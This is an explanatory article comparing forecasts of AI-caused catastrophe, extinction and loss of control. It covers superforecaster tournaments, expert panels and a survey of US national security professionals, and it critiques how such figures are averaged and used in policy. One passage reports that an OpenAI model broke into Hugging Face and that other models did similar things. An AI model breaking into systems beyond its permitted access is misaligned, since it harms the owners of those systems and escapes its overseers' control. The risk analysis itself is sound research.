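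## What probabilities do forecasters and security experts give?

Median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 range from about 2% to 12% in the two largest forecasting projects on the subject. Estimates for extinction are lower, mostly between 0.4% and 5%. American national security professionals gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%.

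These numbers are people's beliefs, and they vary a great deal with how the question is worded, who answers it and how the answers are averaged.

### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They forecast alone and in teams, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

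The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's newest figures on catastrophe, collected in May and June 2026. Panellists answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

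Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction, according to El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The most detailed study of security professionals is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published in September.

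| Who answered | When | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI specialists | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI specialists | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (Grace) | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None given | 5% |
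| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (a mean) |
| US security professionals | April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% |
| US security professionals | April–July 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people | 2050 | Below 5% |
| US security professionals | April–July 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 50 years | Below 1% |
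| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

These studies are less independent than they look. Two of the security survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and the survey's lead author also contributed to the Delphi study.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, about 80 times the security survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. The Delphi study's threshold was either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. An AI-driven market crash that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic in that study.

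LEAP used the same $100 billion threshold for a much milder category, a "major AI-driven harm event," which also includes any event that kills at least 50 people. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The Delphi and LEAP figures for "catastrophe" are not comparable, because an expensive accident could meet the Delphi definition, while LEAP's requires hundreds of millions of deaths.

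The forecasts differ as much in the periods they cover as in the events they predict. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A 10% chance in every five-year period would compound to 79% over 75 years. The 18 probabilities should not be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

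The tournament and LEAP counted deaths, so their figures in the table exclude a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive. Grace's question includes permanent disempowerment, which may be one reason its median is higher than the tournament's figures for extinction. That median is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, though his estimate covers only the period to 2070. When Grace and colleagues asked instead how likely such an outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. It should have been no higher, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome.

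### The same answers, averaged two ways

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The median (middle) estimate is 2%, while the mean is 13.6%. One newspaper could accurately report that experts see a one-in-fifty chance, and another that they see about a one-in-seven chance.

If the most worried person raised their estimate from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 19.6% and the median would stay at 2%. Raising the middle estimate from 2% to 4% would double the median but barely change the mean.

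This happens with real answers too. Among the researchers in Grace's survey whose median answer for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the mean was about 16%, and people quote both numbers as what AI researchers think. The Delphi study reports means, which is part of the reason its figures look so high.

The mean makes sense if a reader thinks the five people are equally likely to be right, but a reader who suspects that the 60% was careless would prefer the median, because it doesn't depend on how extreme that answer is. The full list is more informative than either, since it shows that four people think the danger is small and one puts it above 50%.

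### The survey of national security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. It sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed survey and received 111. Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-authored the survey, said forecasters had previously found such people very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

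All the respondents were based in the United States and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they do not represent the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue. Sixteen answered in interviews, where some may have given the answers they thought respectable. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

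The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis, and nothing in the published methods suggests that the funder altered any answers. But a funder with a strong position can affect which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them. The survey is still more useful than most work by interested parties because it describes its method in detail.

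#### Loss of control

The respondents' median probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but their answers varied widely. The middle half ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards both ends, so few people gave a figure near the median. Most still thought the possibility serious, with 87% putting it at 10% or more, the result DiMolfetta reported.

The meaning of "outside human control" is also uncertain. The survey report uses only that phrase, but the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that there would be "no way to regain it". A respondent who pictured a rogue agent loose on the internet for a week could reasonably give a far higher probability than one who pictured a permanent loss of control.

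The median estimate of the probability of loss of control was 33%, which the press release also misreports as 33% of respondents expecting loss of control. Half of the respondents thought it at least twice as likely not to happen as to happen, yet at the launch event Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would.

Respondents gave much lower figures for mass death. 26% of them put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and 40% put it at 5% or more. A respondent who gave 33% for loss of control and 3% for the catastrophe would have to think that, after a loss of control, the chance of such a catastrophe was at most about one in eleven. Most respondents evidently did not think loss of control would necessarily cause mass death, which fits RAND's finding that killing everyone would be physically very hard.

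The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face and that other companies' models had done similar things. Respondents might now give higher figures for loss of control.

### Base rates, causal arguments and timelines

Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Modern humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. From that record, a simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.03%. A forecaster might then raise the figure to allow for new technology, but would want good evidence before raising it a hundredfold.

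AI specialists more often start with a causal argument such as Carlsmith's. They point out that no earlier century had machines smarter than people, so 3,000 centuries of human survival are weak evidence about the next one. The disagreement is largely about which past events resemble AI. Someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among other large animals will start with a much higher probability than someone who compares it with electricity, who will start near zero.

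Some of the remaining difference comes from definitions and dates. The security professionals' median date for AGI-like systems was 2032, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier than either. But the security survey asked only about human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, while LEAP asked about a commercial system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel would also have to agree that the system existed. LEAP's 2050 median also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

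The estimates also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A commenter on the tournament's announcement suspects that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, other experts might give lower figures. Skilled forecasters don't all give low estimates, however. Another commenter points out that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record in public contests, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

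### Arguing for months without agreeing

The tournament's organisers hoped that the two sides would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the questions will not be settled for decades. They cite as evidence that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

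In comments on the announcement, participants describe anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. One participant had forgotten the original reasoning by the time a reply came. One wanted calls in which people could question each other's assumptions. The lack of agreement may therefore reflect a poor format as well as stubbornness.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed sharply. The "concerned" participants, all domain experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Participants worked together to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds.

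Again neither group moved far. Even one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics thought AI could do such damage but doubted that it would within a century.

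Different views about the speed of AI progress can explain only a small part of this gap. LEAP's experts raised their estimates about fivefold, from 2% to 10% by 2100, when they assumed rapid rather than slow progress, whereas the concerned group's 20% is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Similarly, the tournament participants most and least worried about AI broadly agreed on 45 forecasts about the nearer future.

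### How the short-range forecasts fared

The tournament's superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance by 2100, and its AI specialists gave it 3%. Nobody would be left to score these forecasts after an extinction. If people are still alive in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, since they gave survival a 99.62% chance and the specialists gave it 97%.

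Researchers can score shorter forecasts and ask whether the people who made them deserve more trust about the rest. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
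|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, and there the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts tended to expect fast progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

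Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so the results give little reason to trust one side over the other about extinction.

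The mathematics contest results undermine one possible reason for the superforecasters' low figures, the belief that AI would advance slowly. Anyone who thought AI safe this century for that reason should now be more worried. The results are only weak evidence against the view that people would survive even very capable AI.

LEAP's experts may still be underestimating progress. In spring 2026 they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on METR software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

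People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the scale they use. According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. Someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But the public's answers differed so much between the two scales that even a much weaker effect could change an expert's estimate tenfold.

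### The case against using these numbers in policy

Forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events are poor stand-ins for distant ones. Someone who gives a 3% chance of extinction has no earlier forecasts to check for accuracy, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check hundreds.

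People also drop the qualifications from numbers when they repeat them. In LEAP's first report, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched events. The report presented this result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but someone could expect that share while being certain that the rapid scenario would not come true. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

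Another objection is that very high stakes can make a precaution look justified even when there is little evidence for the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive and a 20% risk, it would save 164 million lives on average. But a made-up risk of 0.001% would still give 8,200 lives, so the same method could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster.

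Defenders of the estimates reply that governments cannot avoid judging the risk. By allowing or banning the development of superintelligence by companies, a government in effect decides whether the danger is acceptable. Stating a probability lets other people see that judgement and challenge it. The phrase "a real possibility" could mean 0.12% to one official and 20% to another, and they might never discover that they disagreed.

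The disagreement doesn't always affect whether a measure is worth taking. At the sceptics' 0.12%, the same safety measure would still save about a million lives on average, if the catastrophe killed everyone and the measure worked as supposed. A cheap measure would therefore be worth taking on either estimate, but an expensive one, such as halting AI development for decades, could be worthwhile at 20% and a mistake at 0.12%.

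This reply is convincing when the estimates are compared with each other, but not when a single figure is used alone. LEAP's experts may be wrong about both 2% and 10%, but their view that rapid progress is several times more dangerous than slow progress is still useful to a government deciding how fast to develop AI. A policy that makes sense only if the risk is above 7% needs better evidence than these surveys can provide.

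### How much risk is acceptable?

The security survey also included a question about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's best-known finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents 34 of the 111 respondents. Of the 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower one. Someone who put the risk at 2% and their limit at 4% could have chosen the same range for both. The share of the 56 who thought the risk was above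 their limit is therefore somewhere between 45% and 61%. A chart heading in the report overstates this result by saying that "most experts" were above their limit.

A large minority of people who had worked on AI and national security thought the country was taking a bigger risk than they could justify. But when asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Evidently, many who thought the risk was too high either did not conclude that safety should come first or did not connect the two questions.

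In their foreword to the survey, Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, and the retired general Jack Shanahan compare this choice with one the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 article that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, later said that the physicists had never treated it as a matter of probability, and that they had shown it could not happen.

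If Buck's account is right, Compton's limit was more than 3,000 times stricter than a limit of 1%. The survey could not have identified anyone who shared that limit, because its lowest answer, "below 1%", covered everything from 0.9% down to zero. A limit of 1% for a disaster that kills 10 million people means accepting 100,000 deaths on average. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk management systems treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it.

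Compton's colleagues could calculate how fast a burning atmosphere would lose heat, and other physicists could check the result. AI developers have no equation that shows whether a future system will stay under control. A catastrophe would also harm people outside the country that sought AI leadership, and they have no say in the limit on acceptable risk.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to agree on which uses of AI to forbid than on how much risk to accept. Their respondents found it easier to agree on forbidden uses. 96% agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military action that could escalate a conflict between states. Neither rule depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.12% or 20%. But these rules would not limit how capable an AI company could make its next model, so governments would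 still have to decide how much risk to allow in developing models.
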